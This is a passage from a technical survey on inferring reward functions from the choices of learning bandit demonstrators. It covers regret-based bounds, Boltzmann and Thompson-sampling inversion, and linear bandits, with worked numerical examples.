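An observer may be able to infer rewards without knowing the algorithm if it knows that the demonstrator explores as little as possible. If a demonstrator's regret grows more slowly than any positive power of the number of rounds T on every bandit, the Lai–Robbins bound implies that it must pull each worse arm at least about (log T)/KL times, where KL is the KL divergence from that arm's reward distribution to the best arm's. Some demonstrators attain this bound in the limit, so the constant multiplying log T in their pull counts depends only on the arms.

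The following derivation is new and unpublished. Lai and Robbins's bound applies to single runs as well as to averages, so the chance that the arm gets noticeably fewer pulls than log T/KL goes to zero. If the demonstrator attains the bound, the arm's average count isn't noticeably higher than log T/KL. Since the count is almost never noticeably below this level and its average is close to it, the count must usually be close to it too. The observer can therefore set log T/n equal to the divergence and solve for the arm's mean. With 0/1 rewards, a best mean of 0.75 and 15 pulls in 10,000 rounds, this gives 0.22 for arm 2, whose true mean is 0.25.

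The weakness of this method is that attaining the bound in the limit doesn't constrain how much a demonstrator explores at any particular T. A demonstrator that explored ten times as much as necessary in every demonstration shorter than a billion rounds, and explored efficiently in longer ones, would still attain the bound in the limit. The observer's estimate is consistent, but the observer can't know how far off it is after 10,000 rounds.

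Knowing how the expected regret grows also isn't enough, because a typical run can look quite different from the average. Han and colleagues describe a UCB demonstrator with very narrow confidence widths whose regret in a typical run grows only about as fast as log log T. Its expected regret grows at least as fast as log T, because in rare runs it pulls a worse arm very often. An observer who sees one typical run and uses the expected regret to interpret the pull count would greatly overestimate the gap.

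### Assuming only that regret is low

Abdel Sadek and colleagues make an even weaker assumption, that the demonstrator's regret over T rounds is at most f(T), for some function f that grows more slowly than T. They assume nothing else about how it chooses arms. After each round the observer has to predict the reward function, and its predictions can be scored in more than one way.

The lenient score depends only on which arm the predicted reward function ranks first. The observer's loss is the reward it would give up by pulling that arm. The observer can copy the demonstrator's previous pull by predicting a reward of 1 for that arm and 0 for every other. Its recommendations are then an arbitrary first guess, which loses at most 1, followed by the demonstrator's first T − 1 pulls, so its total loss is at most 1 + f(T). For the UCB demonstrator in the running example, this is about 32 over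 10,000 rounds.

An observer who must give a single answer at the end can name the most-pulled arm. With K arms, the demonstrator pulled this arm in at least T/K rounds, and each pull added the arm's gap to the regret. If the regret is at most f(T), the gap is at most K·f(T)/T. This is 0.006 in the running example if the observer knows that the regret is at most 31. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use essentially this argument to convert predictions made in every round into a single prediction.

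By the same reasoning, every other arm's gap is at most f(T)/nᵢ. For arm 2, with 62 pulls, this limit is 0.5, which equals the true gap because the observer was told the exact regret. If the observer knew only that the regret was at most √T, or 100, the limit would be 1.6, which is too loose to be useful. Low regret therefore constrains the gap least for the arms that a no-regret demonstrator rarely pulls. These are all upper limits, so none of them rules out a gap of zero.

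The strict score adds up the errors in the predicted rewards themselves, counting only the arm with the largest error in each round. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a total that grows more slowly than T. The counterexample in their appendix is the demonstrator described earlier, which always pulls arm 1. With two arms, the rewards could be 0.5 and 0.5, or 1 and 0. Any prediction is off by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases, and averaging over rounds doesn't reduce this error.

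The observer would still fail if it knew more about the overall level of rewards. The two reward functions in the counterexample have the same total, so knowing the total would not distinguish them. Knowing the best mean would exclude one of them, but the rewards could then be 1 and 1, or 1 and 0, and these two possibilities are even further apart. The same example shows that the observer would also fail at a target between the two scores, which is to predict only how a person with these rewards would choose under the softmax rule.

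### How this fits with consistent estimation

Guo and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate every gap from a single demonstration, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that nothing beyond the best arm can be guaranteed. These results don't conflict because they make different assumptions about what the observer knows. Guo and colleagues fix the demonstrator's algorithm and tell the observer what it is before letting the rewards vary. In the impossibility proof, the observer must choose its method first, and the demonstrator can then use any algorithm that has low regret on the rewards in question.

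If the observer knew that the demonstrator was running UCB, it would know that the demonstrator doesn't always pull arm 1, since UCB begins by trying every arm. It would also know how the pull counts depend on the gaps. Guo and colleagues' estimator therefore meets the stricter standard when its assumptions hold. In the running example, an observer who updated the estimate after every round would accumulate an error of roughly 500 over 10,000 rounds. For longer demonstrations, the accumulated error grows about as fast as T/√(log T), only slightly slower than T.

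Guo and colleagues' lower bound also covers the demonstrator that always pulls arm 1. This demonstrator's expected pull count for arm 2 is zero, so no estimator can guarantee an error below 1/16, even when the algorithm is known. The two papers' results differ only for demonstrators that explore, where the observer can't infer from low regret alone how exploration depends on the gaps.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a positive result by replacing the no-regret assumption with a softmax rule, under which the demonstrator never stops pulling the worse arms. They leave open whether their results apply to random rewards. The argument for copying the previous pull still applies if each arm's reward is replaced by its mean, because copying only shifts the demonstrator's losses by one round.

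### What bidders reveal when the auction is known

An observer can infer much more about rewards from low regret if they already know part of what each choice would have earned. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) study advertisers who bid repeatedly for space beside search results. They assume that an advertiser learns to bid with low regret, and use this to bound how much a click is worth to that advertiser.

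For example, suppose a bidder enters 1,000 auctions and bids $2 in each. The winner pays the highest competing bid. The observer has a record of every auction, so it can work out what would have happened at other bids.

| Bid | Auctions won | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 100 | $80 |
| $2 (actual) | 400 | $600 |
| $3 | 600 | $1,050 |

Let v be what a win is worth to the bidder, and suppose the bidder's total regret is at most $20, so that no fixed bid would have left it more than $20 better off. Bidding $3 would have brought 200 more wins for another $450, so 200v − 450 ≤ 20 and v is at most $2.35. Bidding $1 would have saved $520 but lost 300 wins, so 520 − 300v ≤ 20 and v is at least $1.67. The observer can calculate these bounds without knowing how the bidder learned to bid.

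In bandit terms, each possible bid is an arm. All the arms' rewards depend on the same unknown number, v, and the auction records supply everything else. We can infer an upper limit on v when the demonstrator rejects a high bid, and a lower limit when it rejects a low one. But in the casino, each arm has its own unknown mean. The demonstrator rejected arm 2, which shows only that arm 2 isn't much better than arm 1, so arm 2 could have any sufficiently low mean.

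The method still gives a range of values. In the example, the range would be $1.73 to $2.25 even if the regret were zero, because any value in it makes $2 the best of the three bids. More closely spaced alternative bids would narrow the range. The observer also has to assume a limit on the regret. Nekipelov and colleagues therefore find all the pairs of value and regret that are consistent with the bids, which gives a range of values for each assumed level of regret.

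### Combining several imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies similar inequalities to several demonstrators at once, none of whom needs to be optimal. The paper allows actions to change the situation a demonstrator faces next, but the idea is easiest to see in a bandit. Each demonstrator has a declared upper limit ε on how much reward it loses per round. The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

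The approach doesn't assume any particular rule for making choices, and it ignores the order of the pulls. But it does assume that the declared limits don't exclude any reward function the observer is looking for. Kim and colleagues set the scale by convention, requiring the rewards to be nonnegative and add up to 1. The means in the running example, 0.75 and 0.25, already meet this requirement.

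The UCB demonstrator in that example pulls arm 2 in 0.62% of rounds and loses 0.0031 per round. If the declared limit on loss per round is exactly 0.0031, arm 1 can be better than arm 2 by at most 0.0031/0.0062, or 0.5, and arm 2 can be better than arm 1 by at most about 0.003. Every gap in between is feasible. A limit of 0.01 would not restrict how much better arm 1 can be, because two rewards that add up to 1 can't differ by more than 1. With a limit of 0.002, the observer would conclude that arm 1 is better by at most 0.32, which excludes the true gap of 0.5.

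Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the feasible set. Kim and colleagues show that it does shrink if the new demonstrator tries enough actions that the others did not and its declared limit on loss is low enough. Even a bad demonstrator can therefore be informative if the observer knows how bad it is. Suppose the first demonstrator always pulls arm 1, which allows arm 1 to be better by any amount up to 1. If a second demonstrator always pulls arm 2, with a declared loss of at most 0.5 per round, the largest possible gap falls to 0.5.

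Kim and colleagues measure success by how much the truly best behaviour could lose under any reward function in the feasible set, not by whether the true reward function is recovered. In the running example with UCB, always pulling arm 1 loses at most about 0.003 per round under any feasible rewards, so the observer has done very well by this measure. One of their guarantees requires some mixture of the demonstrators to be close to optimal. Another requires no near-optimal demonstrator, but the demonstrators must cover enough of the alternatives and the declared limits must be close to the actual losses. They also construct cases in which their bound becomes as small as desired while two common methods, one based on a model of random choice and the other on ranking the demonstrators, keep a fixed error.

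The feasible set always includes equal rewards for all actions, because no demonstrator loses anything under them. Kim and colleagues recognise this problem and add criteria for choosing among the feasible reward functions. In a bandit, the observer could instead use a lower limit on the demonstrator's loss. If it knew that the UCB demonstrator lost between 0.0030 and 0.0031 per round, and that arm 1 was the better arm, the gap would have to be between 0.48 and 0.50. Knowing the algorithm similarly provides both lower and upper limits, as with elimination's two-width rule.

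## What can be recovered from a demonstrator that chooses at random?

UCB and elimination demonstrators use the rewards they have seen to pick a definite arm, while others use them to set probabilities and then draw the next arm at random. Under Boltzmann choice and Thompson sampling, but not epsilon-greedy, these probabilities depend on how far ahead the demonstrator believes the leading arm is, so an observer who knew the probabilities in a given round could calculate that gap. But the observer sees only pulls and has to estimate the probabilities first.

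### Boltzmann choice

Boltzmann choice is the softmax rule from the start of the report, except that β multiplies the rewards instead of dividing them. The demonstrator pulls arm i with probability proportional to exp(β·R̂ᵢ), where R̂ᵢ is its current estimate of the arm's mean reward. When β is zero, it picks arms uniformly at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always pulling the arm with the highest estimate. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* traces rules of this kind to the choice axiom that R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959.

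For any two arms, the logarithm of the odds is β times the believed gap D:

log(p₁/p₂) = β·D.

The other arms don't affect these odds, so the observer can work out the gaps one pair at a time. With β = 4, arm 2 gets about 12% of the pulls if the believed gap is 0.5 and about 17% if it is 0.4. An observer who doesn't know β can recover only the ratios between gaps.

A demonstrator with a fixed β never stops making mistakes. In the running example with β = 4, it would pull arm 2 about 1,192 times in 10,000 rounds, for a regret of 596, and the regret would keep growing in proportion to T. A no-regret demonstrator therefore has to raise β over time, but Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, show that it is hard to choose how fast. If β exceeds 2·log t in every round t, there is a bandit on which an unlucky start can keep the demonstrator on the worse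 arm forever. If β equals 2·log t and the gap is 0.25, even a demonstrator that knew the means would pull the worse arm about 190 times in 10,000 rounds, and this number grows as √T. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues attribute the problem to the rule ignoring uncertainty, since it treats a sample mean based on two rewards like one based on two thousand.

### Averaging the choices

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that β is fixed and known to the observer, and that the demonstrator's estimates converge to the true rewards. Specifically, they assume that the largest error among the arms in each round, summed over T rounds, is at most f(T), which grows no faster than some power of T below 1. They have to assume separately that the demonstrator learns because, as they remark, Boltzmann choice with a fixed β describes an inability to optimise, not a way of exploring.

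Their observer uses the share of pulls that each arm has received so far, p(i) = nᵢ/t, as if it were the demonstrator's choice probability, and solves for the rewards:

Rᵢ = (1/β)·(log p(i) − average of log p over all arms) + S/K.

Here S is the sum of the K arms' mean rewards. The observer has to know S to determine the overall level of the rewards, just as Guo and colleagues' observer has to know the best mean. The gaps don't depend on S.

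In the running example, S is 1. With β = 4 and pull counts of 8,808 and 1,192, the formula gives 0.75 and 0.25. Randomness in the pull counts gives the estimated gap a standard error of about 0.008. The demonstrator's estimates were also wrong for much of the demonstration, and their average has an error of roughly 0.019. Together, these errors give the observer a total error of about 0.02. Elimination with α = 0.25 gives almost the same accuracy and regret.

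The guarantee has two corresponding terms. Once every arm has been pulled, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in every arm's reward after t rounds is at most

(1/p_min)·[(2/β)·√(2·log(2KT/δ)/t) + f(t)/t].

The proof has three steps:

1. The arms' shares of the pulls are close to the average of the probabilities that the demonstrator used. The difference is a sum of unpredictable steps of limited size, so it is small compared with t.
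2. That average is close to the probabilities the demonstrator would use if it knew the rewards, because a small change in the estimates changes the softmax probabilities only slightly.
3. Taking logarithms turns probabilities into rewards, but it magnifies errors in small probabilities. This is the source of the factor 1/p_min, where p_min is the smallest of the arms' observed shares and ideal probabilities.

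If f grows as √t, both terms shrink as 1/√t, apart from a logarithm in the first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues infer that the observer's error about the demonstrator's estimates outweighs the demonstrator's own error. This describes the bounds but need not hold for the errors themselves, and in the running example the demonstrator's error is larger. The bound is also loose there, since its first term alone is 0.22 with δ = 0.05, about fifty times the error in each mean from counting pulls.

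Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave two conjectures open. The first is that, for bandits, some method can keep the total KL divergence between the predicted and the true Boltzmann probabilities below a constant times β√(KT). The second is a similar statement for agents whose actions change the situation they face next. Either conjecture, if true, would also limit the loss from following the observer's recommended action.

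A weaker form of the first conjecture follows from the guarantee, although the paper does not state this. If every predicted reward is within e of the truth, the divergence is at most 2βe and the recommended arm is at most 2e worse than the best. Both totals therefore grow more slowly than T, at least after the demonstrator has tried every arm. This form is weaker because the proven bound contains 1/p_min, which grows exponentially with β, while the conjectured bound grows only in proportion to β.

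### Thompson sampling

A Thompson-sampling demonstrator starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the arms' possible means, and updates it as rewards arrive. The updated distribution is the posterior. Each round has three steps, as in the algorithm given by *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025):

1. The demonstrator draws a plausible mean for each arm from the posterior.
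2. It pulls the arm whose drawn mean is highest.
3. It updates the posterior with the reward.

If a demonstrator pulls each arm with the probability it assigns to that arm being the best, its beliefs can be read from how often it pulls each arm in the same state of knowledge. With two arms, pulling arm 2 with probability 0.2 means it believes there is a 20% chance that arm 2 is better than arm 1.

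Suppose the posterior for each arm is Gaussian and independent of the other's, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂. These are the demonstrator's uncertainties about the two means. With two arms, the believed gap is

D = √(s₁² + s₂²)·Φ⁻¹(p₁),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The observer can calculate the uncertainties without seeing any rewards, because for Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ they depend only on the pull counts:

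s = 1/√(1/s₀² + n/σ²),

where s₀ is the uncertainty before the first pull. If s₀ and σ are both 1, an arm's uncertainty is 0.1 after 99 pulls and about 0.3 after 10. With 0/1 rewards, the uncertainty would also depend on the rewards themselves, so the observer could only approximate it.

The uncertainties matter because they can change how often the demonstrator pulls each arm even when the believed gap stays the same. A demonstrator with uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.3 and a believed gap of 0.266 pulls arm 2 with probability 0.2. Halving both uncertainties would lower that probability to about 0.05. Under Boltzmann choice, halving them would not change the probability.

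### Inverting the probabilities

With more than two arms, no simple formula turns Thompson sampling's probabilities into believed gaps. Petriconi and colleagues therefore study a family of approximations that are easy to invert. A demonstrator in this family pulls arm i with probability

qᵢ = v((mᵢ − h)/sᵢ),

where mᵢ is its estimate of arm i's mean and v is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The threshold h is the same for every arm and makes the probabilities add up to 1. An arm is therefore more likely to be pulled if its estimated mean is high. For an arm below the threshold, more uncertainty also makes a pull more likely.

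To recover the gaps, the observer calculates zᵢ = v⁻¹(qᵢ) for each arm. The estimated mean is then mᵢ = zᵢ·sᵢ + h. The observer doesn't know h, but it cancels when one mean is subtracted from another:

D = z₁s₁ − z₂s₂.

Suppose the demonstrator chooses between two arms with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and its uncertainties about them are 0.1 and 0.3. If v is the standard normal CDF Φ, then z₁ is 0.842 and z₂ is −0.842, so the believed gap is 0.842 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.337. The exact formula for two-arm Thompson sampling gives 0.842 × √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.266.

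The difference comes from the threshold. Thompson sampling chooses an arm if its draw exceeds the highest of the other draws, which is itself random. *LITE* (Menet, Hübotter and colleagues, 2025) developed the normal-curve version as a fast approximation for large numbers of arms, and replaced that highest draw with a fixed number. This is reasonable when there are many other arms, since the maximum of many draws varies little. With only one other arm, ignoring the randomness of its draw makes the formula add the uncertainties directly instead of adding their squares. The result is too large by a factor between 1 and √2. The factor is √2 when the two uncertainties are equal and approaches 1 when one of them dominates, as happens once the demonstrator rarely pulls arm 2.

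Petriconi and colleagues also use a second curve, which they call Ψ:

Ψ(x) = exp(−(√(x² + 4) − x)²/8).

A demonstrator that uses Ψ is provably no-regret, with regret of about √(KT) up to logarithmic factors. Nobody has proved this for the normal curve, but the normal curve is closer than Ψ to Thompson sampling in the worked example, as the table shows.

| Rule the observer assumes | Believed gap from probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 |
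|---|---|
| Exact Thompson sampling | 0.266 |
| Normal curve | 0.337 |
| Boltzmann choice with β = 4 | 0.347 |
| Ψ | 0.454 |

The observer therefore still needs to know how the demonstrator chooses. To account for this, Petriconi and colleagues measure how far the demonstrator's probabilities and believed gaps can differ from those of a reference demonstrator with the same history, and they include both differences in their error bound. For Thompson sampling with the same prior, the difference in believed gaps is zero because the two demonstrators update their beliefs identically and differ only in how they act on them.

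The observer must also know the prior and σ. In simulations, Petriconi and colleagues gave the observer a prior variance for one arm that ranged from a quarter to four times the correct value. The errors were largest early on and then generally faded. After 10 pulls, assuming a prior variance of 4 instead of 1 changes the uncertainty only from 0.302 to 0.312. A wrong σ would cause a more lasting error. After many pulls the uncertainty is about σ/√n, so an observer who assumed twice the correct σ would double its estimate of every believed gap, however long the demonstration lasted.

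### Estimating a probability from pulls

An observer learns very little from one pull about how likely the demonstrator was to choose that arm. If the demonstrator pulls arm 2, the observer can rule out a probability of zero, but 0.2 and 0.3 both remain plausible. Watching more pulls doesn't necessarily help, because the demonstrator learns from each reward and has new probabilities in the next round.

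This problem goes away if the demonstrator updates its beliefs in batches, for example once every 500 rounds. Its choice probabilities are then constant within each batch, so the observer can estimate them from each arm's share of the pulls. If arm 2's true probability is 0.2, its share has a standard error of 0.018. In the worked example, the normal-curve estimate of the believed gap then has a standard error of about 0.026, which would fall to 0.013 with batches of 2,000 rounds.

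However, larger batches make the demonstrator learn more slowly. With 20,000 rounds and batches of 2,000, it updates its beliefs only nine times before its last batch, and it makes its first 2,000 choices before learning from any reward.

Without batches, the observer has to assume something about how the probabilities change over time. It could fit a model of this change to the whole sequence of pulls. Petriconi and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which uses each arm's share of the pulls in the last 20, 50 or 100 rounds. A short window contains few pulls, while a long one mixes probabilities from different stages of learning. They tested this method only in simulations and give no guarantee of its accuracy.

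### Why inversion fails as choices become certain

As the demonstrator settles on arm 1, small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the estimate of the believed gap. Suppose the uncertainties are still 0.1 and 0.3 and the demonstrator uses exact Thompson sampling. If the observer underestimates arm 2's probability by 0.005, the estimated gap rises by 0.006 when the true probability is 0.2, but by 0.079 when it is 0.01. The next table shows the effect of random variation in a batch of 500 pulls.

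| Probability of arm 2 | Believed gap | Expected pulls of arm 2 | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 100 | 0.020 |
| 0.05 | 0.52 | 25 | 0.030 |
| 0.01 | 0.74 | 5 | 0.053 |
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.5 | Often no estimate |

The standard error grows fairly slowly at first, because the share of a rarely pulled arm also varies less. In the last row, though, the demonstrator has a 61% chance of never pulling arm 2 in the batch. The formula would then give an infinite gap, and the observer could conclude only that the believed gap is large.

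Petriconi and colleagues therefore invert only what they call relevant rounds. A round is relevant if the demonstrator pulls an arm other than the reference arm, the arm with the most pulls overall, and both arms have a probability of at least γ. A higher γ makes the inversion more stable but leaves fewer rounds to invert. Their guarantee requires γ to be more than twice the largest error in any estimated probability. With four arms and 20,000 rounds, their formula limits that error, with 95% confidence, to 0.094 for batches of 500 and 0.043 for batches of 2,000, so γ would have to exceed about 0.19 or 0.09, respectively.

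### The simulations

The main simulations used four arms with mean rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The rewards and the prior for each arm were Gaussian with variance 1. Petriconi and colleagues ran each setting 100 times.

In the first experiment, a demonstrator using Ψ played 20,000 rounds in batches of 500, 1,000 or 2,000, and the observer estimated the demonstrator's choice probabilities from its pulls. Larger batches made these estimates more accurate and the inversion more stable. When the observer knew the exact probabilities, it recovered the believed gaps exactly, as the algebra implies.

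This experiment is a weaker test of learning from a learner than it may appear. All four arms have the same prior, so in the first batch the demonstrator pulls each with probability 0.25 and every believed gap is zero. Each batch is 2,000 rounds, so the demonstrator starts the second with about 500 rewards from each arm. These settings imply that it then pulls the second-best arm with a probability of about 2%. So for any γ between about 0.05 and 0.25, almost all the relevant rounds come from the first batch, when the demonstrator has learned nothing and the observer is trying to recover gaps of zero.

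The second experiment tested demonstrators outside the family over 2,000 rounds, with γ = 0.4 and the observer inverting Ψ. These demonstrators included Thompson sampling, Maillard sampling (a refinement of Boltzmann choice) and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration. Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' own remedy for Boltzmann choice, adds random noise to each arm's sample mean and reduces the noise as that arm is pulled more. The observer knew the exact probabilities, so the errors came only from assuming the wrong rule.

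With two or four arms, the errors were largest for Maillard sampling and smallest for Thompson sampling. Inverting the normal curve instead of Ψ visibly reduced the errors for Thompson sampling and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, in line with the worked example. But Petriconi and colleagues kept only the runs in which the demonstrator's probabilities stayed within γ/2, or 0.2, of the reference demonstrator's, so the results cover only cases where the assumed rule was already roughly right. With eight arms and the normal curve, only three of the 100 runs with Maillard sampling met this condition.

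### An error measure that can fall by itself

Petriconi and colleagues' main measure is the sum of the errors in the relevant rounds divided by the total number of rounds. It therefore equals the average error in relevant rounds multiplied by the share of rounds that are relevant.

Suppose 500 of the first 2,000 rounds are relevant and the average error in them is 0.3. The measure is then 0.075. If the demonstration continues to 20,000 rounds without another relevant round, the measure falls to 0.0075, although the observer has learned nothing more about the gaps.

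The measure can even rank estimates in the wrong order. The following figures cover only the first batch of the four-arm experiment, with γ = 0.2.

| Batch size | Share of rounds that are relevant | Average error in them | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.9% | 0.08 | 0.0015 |
| 2,000 | 7.5% | 0.04 | 0.0031 |

The larger batch halves the average error but doubles the measure, because the demonstrator takes longer to start learning.

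The same caution applies to the theoretical guarantee. For a no-regret demonstrator, the bound on the measure goes to zero as T grows, even if the observer's probability estimates never improve. Part of this decrease is a real gain in accuracy, because the formula multiplies errors in z by the demonstrator's uncertainties, which shrink as it learns. The rest occurs because relevant rounds make up a shrinking share of the total.

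Petriconi and colleagues acknowledge this. They report the average error in relevant rounds alongside the main measure, and in the experiment with other algorithms the average levelled off while the main measure kept falling. They also warn that the very small values with eight arms mostly reflect a lack of relevant rounds. They argue that the measure is still a fair way to rank inversion methods for a given demonstrator, because the observer can't change which rounds are relevant. It is much less useful for comparing demonstrators, batch sizes or demonstrations of different lengths.

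### From believed gaps to true gaps

A perfect inversion recovers what the demonstrator believes, which may be wrong. In the worked example with exact Thompson sampling, the demonstrator's estimate of the gap is 0.266, with a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.316. An observer who shares the demonstrator's prior and recovers this estimate exactly should be just as uncertain about the true gap, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.89.

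Restricting the inversion to relevant rounds makes this problem unavoidable. If a Thompson-sampling demonstrator pulls an arm with probability at least 0.2, it must believe the arm has at least a 20% chance of being better than the reference arm. The believed gap is then at most 0.84 times the demonstrator's uncertainty about it. With γ = 0.4, as in the second experiment, this limit falls to about a quarter of the uncertainty. So the observer can reliably recover the believed gap only in rounds where the demonstrator is still unsure which of the two arms is better. Averaging over many such rounds doesn't help much, because the later beliefs already incorporate the earlier rewards.

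Believed gaps still help predict what the demonstrator will do next. Petriconi and colleagues suggest that a second learner could also use these gaps to improve on the demonstrator, even if the gaps are biased.

An observer can learn more about the true gap from the rare pulls that the restriction excludes. A single pull made with probability 0.001 can't be inverted, but the number of such pulls over a long demonstration depends on the true gap. For Gaussian rewards of variance 1 and 10,000 rounds, a calculation that ignores noise gives about 40 pulls of arm 2 if the gap is 0.5 and 58 if it is 0.4. An observer who knows that the demonstrator uses Thompson sampling can therefore estimate the true gap from the worse arm's pull count, as with UCB, because that count becomes predictable in a long demonstration. The 1/√n limit still applies, and with 40 rewards of variance 1 the standard error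 is about 0.16.

For a Boltzmann demonstrator with a fixed β, the difference between believed and true gaps fades much faster. It keeps pulling every arm in a fixed share of rounds, so the errors in its estimates shrink at a rate of about 1/√T. After a long demonstration, the observer can treat the believed gap as the true one, but only because the demonstrator never stops pulling worse arms.

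## What changes when arms share structure or situations vary?

The demonstrators discussed so far learn about an arm only by pulling it, and they choose among the same arms in every round. In many real problems, the arms share features or the best choice depends on the situation. Either change can make choices much more informative, and sometimes even an expert's choices reveal the rewards.

### Linear bandits

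In a linear bandit, each arm has d known features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. The demonstrator has to learn the weights, which are the same for all arms. In the three-armed example, arm 1 could have the features (1, 0), arm 2 (0, 1) and arm 3 (½, ½), with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The means are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5, as before. But arm 3's mean is now always halfway between the other two, so the demonstrator can learn it without pulling arm 3.

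An arm's pull count therefore no longer reflects only that arm's own rewards, so Guo and colleagues' estimators don't apply here. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates the d weights from a single demonstration. Each arm's mean can then be calculated from its features and these weights.

Their demonstrator uses phased elimination, the counterpart of arm elimination for linear bandits. Each phase has a tolerance ε, which is ½ in the first phase and halves each time. A phase works as follows:

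1. The demonstrator divides its pulls among the surviving arms so that it can estimate all their means accurately. This division, called a G-optimal design, usually gives some arms more pulls than others.
2. It makes the pulls, about (2d/(ι²ε²))·log(|A|ℓ(ℓ+1)/δ) in total. Here ℓ is the number of the phase, |A| is the number of arms, δ is an allowed probability of error, and ι is a setting between 0 and 1.
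3. It estimates the weights by least squares, using only the rewards from this phase.
4. It drops every arm whose estimated mean is more than 2ε below the highest.

With this many pulls, each surviving arm's estimated mean is very likely to be within ιε of the truth. Since ε halves with every phase, each phase is about four times as long as the one before.

### Reading the weights from the last phase

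If the demonstrator drops an arm in a phase with tolerance ε, the arm's estimated gap in that phase was more than 2ε. In the previous phase it was at most 4ε, or the demonstrator would have dropped the arm then. Allowing for errors in the estimates, the true gap is between 2(1 − ι)ε and 4(1 + ι)ε.

This is a wide range. If ι is 0.25 and the demonstrator drops arm 2 of the running example in the third phase, the observer can infer only that the gap is between 0.19 and 0.63. A longer demonstration wouldn't help, because the demonstrator never reconsiders arm 2. Ordinary arm elimination gives a much more precise estimate because it applies its test after every pass.

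The range is more useful when there are many arms and some are almost as good as the best. The demonstrator drops these arms late, when ε is tiny, so the observer learns their means very accurately. Guha and colleagues use only the arms dropped in the last phase. Their observer selects d of these arms that lie in well-separated directions around the best arm, and assigns each a mean of μ* − 2(1 + ι)ε. It then finds the weights that best fit these d means.

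Guha and colleagues assume the observer knows the best arm, its mean μ*, the demonstrator's settings and the arms that survive each phase. They note that an observer could instead treat the most-pulled arm as the best and estimate rewards only up to a common shift.

### How fast the error falls

Guha and colleagues measure the error as the length of the difference between the estimated and true weights, divided by the length of the true weights. Apart from logarithmic factors, and for given arm lengths, their upper bound is proportional to

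d^((2ω−1)/(2ω)) · T^(−(ω−1)/(2ω)).

The last line of their proof prints a different power of T, but the steps before it support this one.

The constant ω describes how flat the set of arms is near the best one, with a larger ω for a flatter set. Each arm is a point whose coordinates are its features, and moving from the best arm to one at a small angle φ from it loses reward roughly proportional to φ^ω. At a sharp corner the loss is proportional to φ, so ω is 1. On a circle the loss is proportional to 1 − cos φ, or about φ²/2, so ω is 2.

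| Shape near the best arm | ω | Bound on the error shrinks as | Increase in T that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 1 | Does not shrink | None is enough |
| Between a corner and a circle | 1.5 | T^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| Circle | 2 | T^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| Flatter than a circle | 4 | T^(−3/8) | About 6 times |
| Limit of very flat shapes | ∞ | T^(−1/2) | 4 times |

The exponent depends on how accurately the observer knows the arms' means and how close together the arms are. A phase with tolerance ε takes about 1/ε² rounds, so by the end of the demonstration ε is about 1/√T, and the observer knows the selected arms' means to about that accuracy. But these arms are at angles of about ε^(1/ω) from the best arm. Because their features are nearly the same, solving for the weights magnifies the error in the means, in effect dividing it by the angle. The error in the weights is therefore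 about ε^(1−1/ω), or T^(−(ω−1)/(2ω)).

With unrelated arms and standard UCB, by contrast, the error shrinks only as 1/√(log T). The gaps between those arms are fixed, so the demonstrator soon has little reason to pull a worse arm. A dense linear bandit always has more arms with smaller gaps to compare, and every comparison helps determine the same d weights. The faster rate therefore depends on having a dense set of arms as well as on linearity. If a linear bandit has only three arms, phased elimination drops the worse two at fixed tolerances, and the observer's error stops shrinking.

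### What the best arm already reveals

The assumption about shape is so strong that the observer hardly needs to watch the demonstrator learn. Suppose the arms form a circle of radius 1. The best arm then points in the same direction as the weight vector, and μ* is that vector's length, so an observer who knows both can multiply them to get the exact weights.

A similar result holds whenever ω is greater than 1. The argument here is new and unpublished, and it assumes that the selected arms surround the best one, as they do in Guha and colleagues' proof. Moving from the best arm to a selected arm lowers the mean reward by at most 4(1 + ι)ε under the true weights, and cannot raise it under any alternative weights that give the best arm the same mean and still make it the best. In that direction, the alternative weights can therefore exceed the true ones by at most about ε divided by the angle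 between the arms. Because the selected arms surround the best arm, this limits the difference in every direction. The same ratio determines Guha and colleagues' bound, so knowing the best arm, its mean and the features of all the arms is enough to achieve the same rate.

An expert who always pulled the best arm would therefore reveal the weights about as well, provided the observer knew μ*. In the casino, by contrast, an expert reveals nothing about the gaps. At a corner, many different weights make the same arm best, and the guarantee fails there too.

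Guha and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order √(d/T), up to logarithmic factors. For any set of weights, there is a second set such that every estimator has at least this error on one of the two. The proof changes the weights by a small step in a random direction. On average, an arm's features overlap only slightly with a random direction in d dimensions, so T rewards provide evidence proportional to T/d about the change. A step of length √(d/T) is therefore too small to detect reliably, even for an observer who sees the rewards.

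Guha and colleagues conclude that their estimator's dependence on T becomes optimal as ω grows. However, the upper and lower bounds apply to different observers. The estimator requires the observer to know the best arm and its mean, but in the lower bound both can differ between the two sets of weights.

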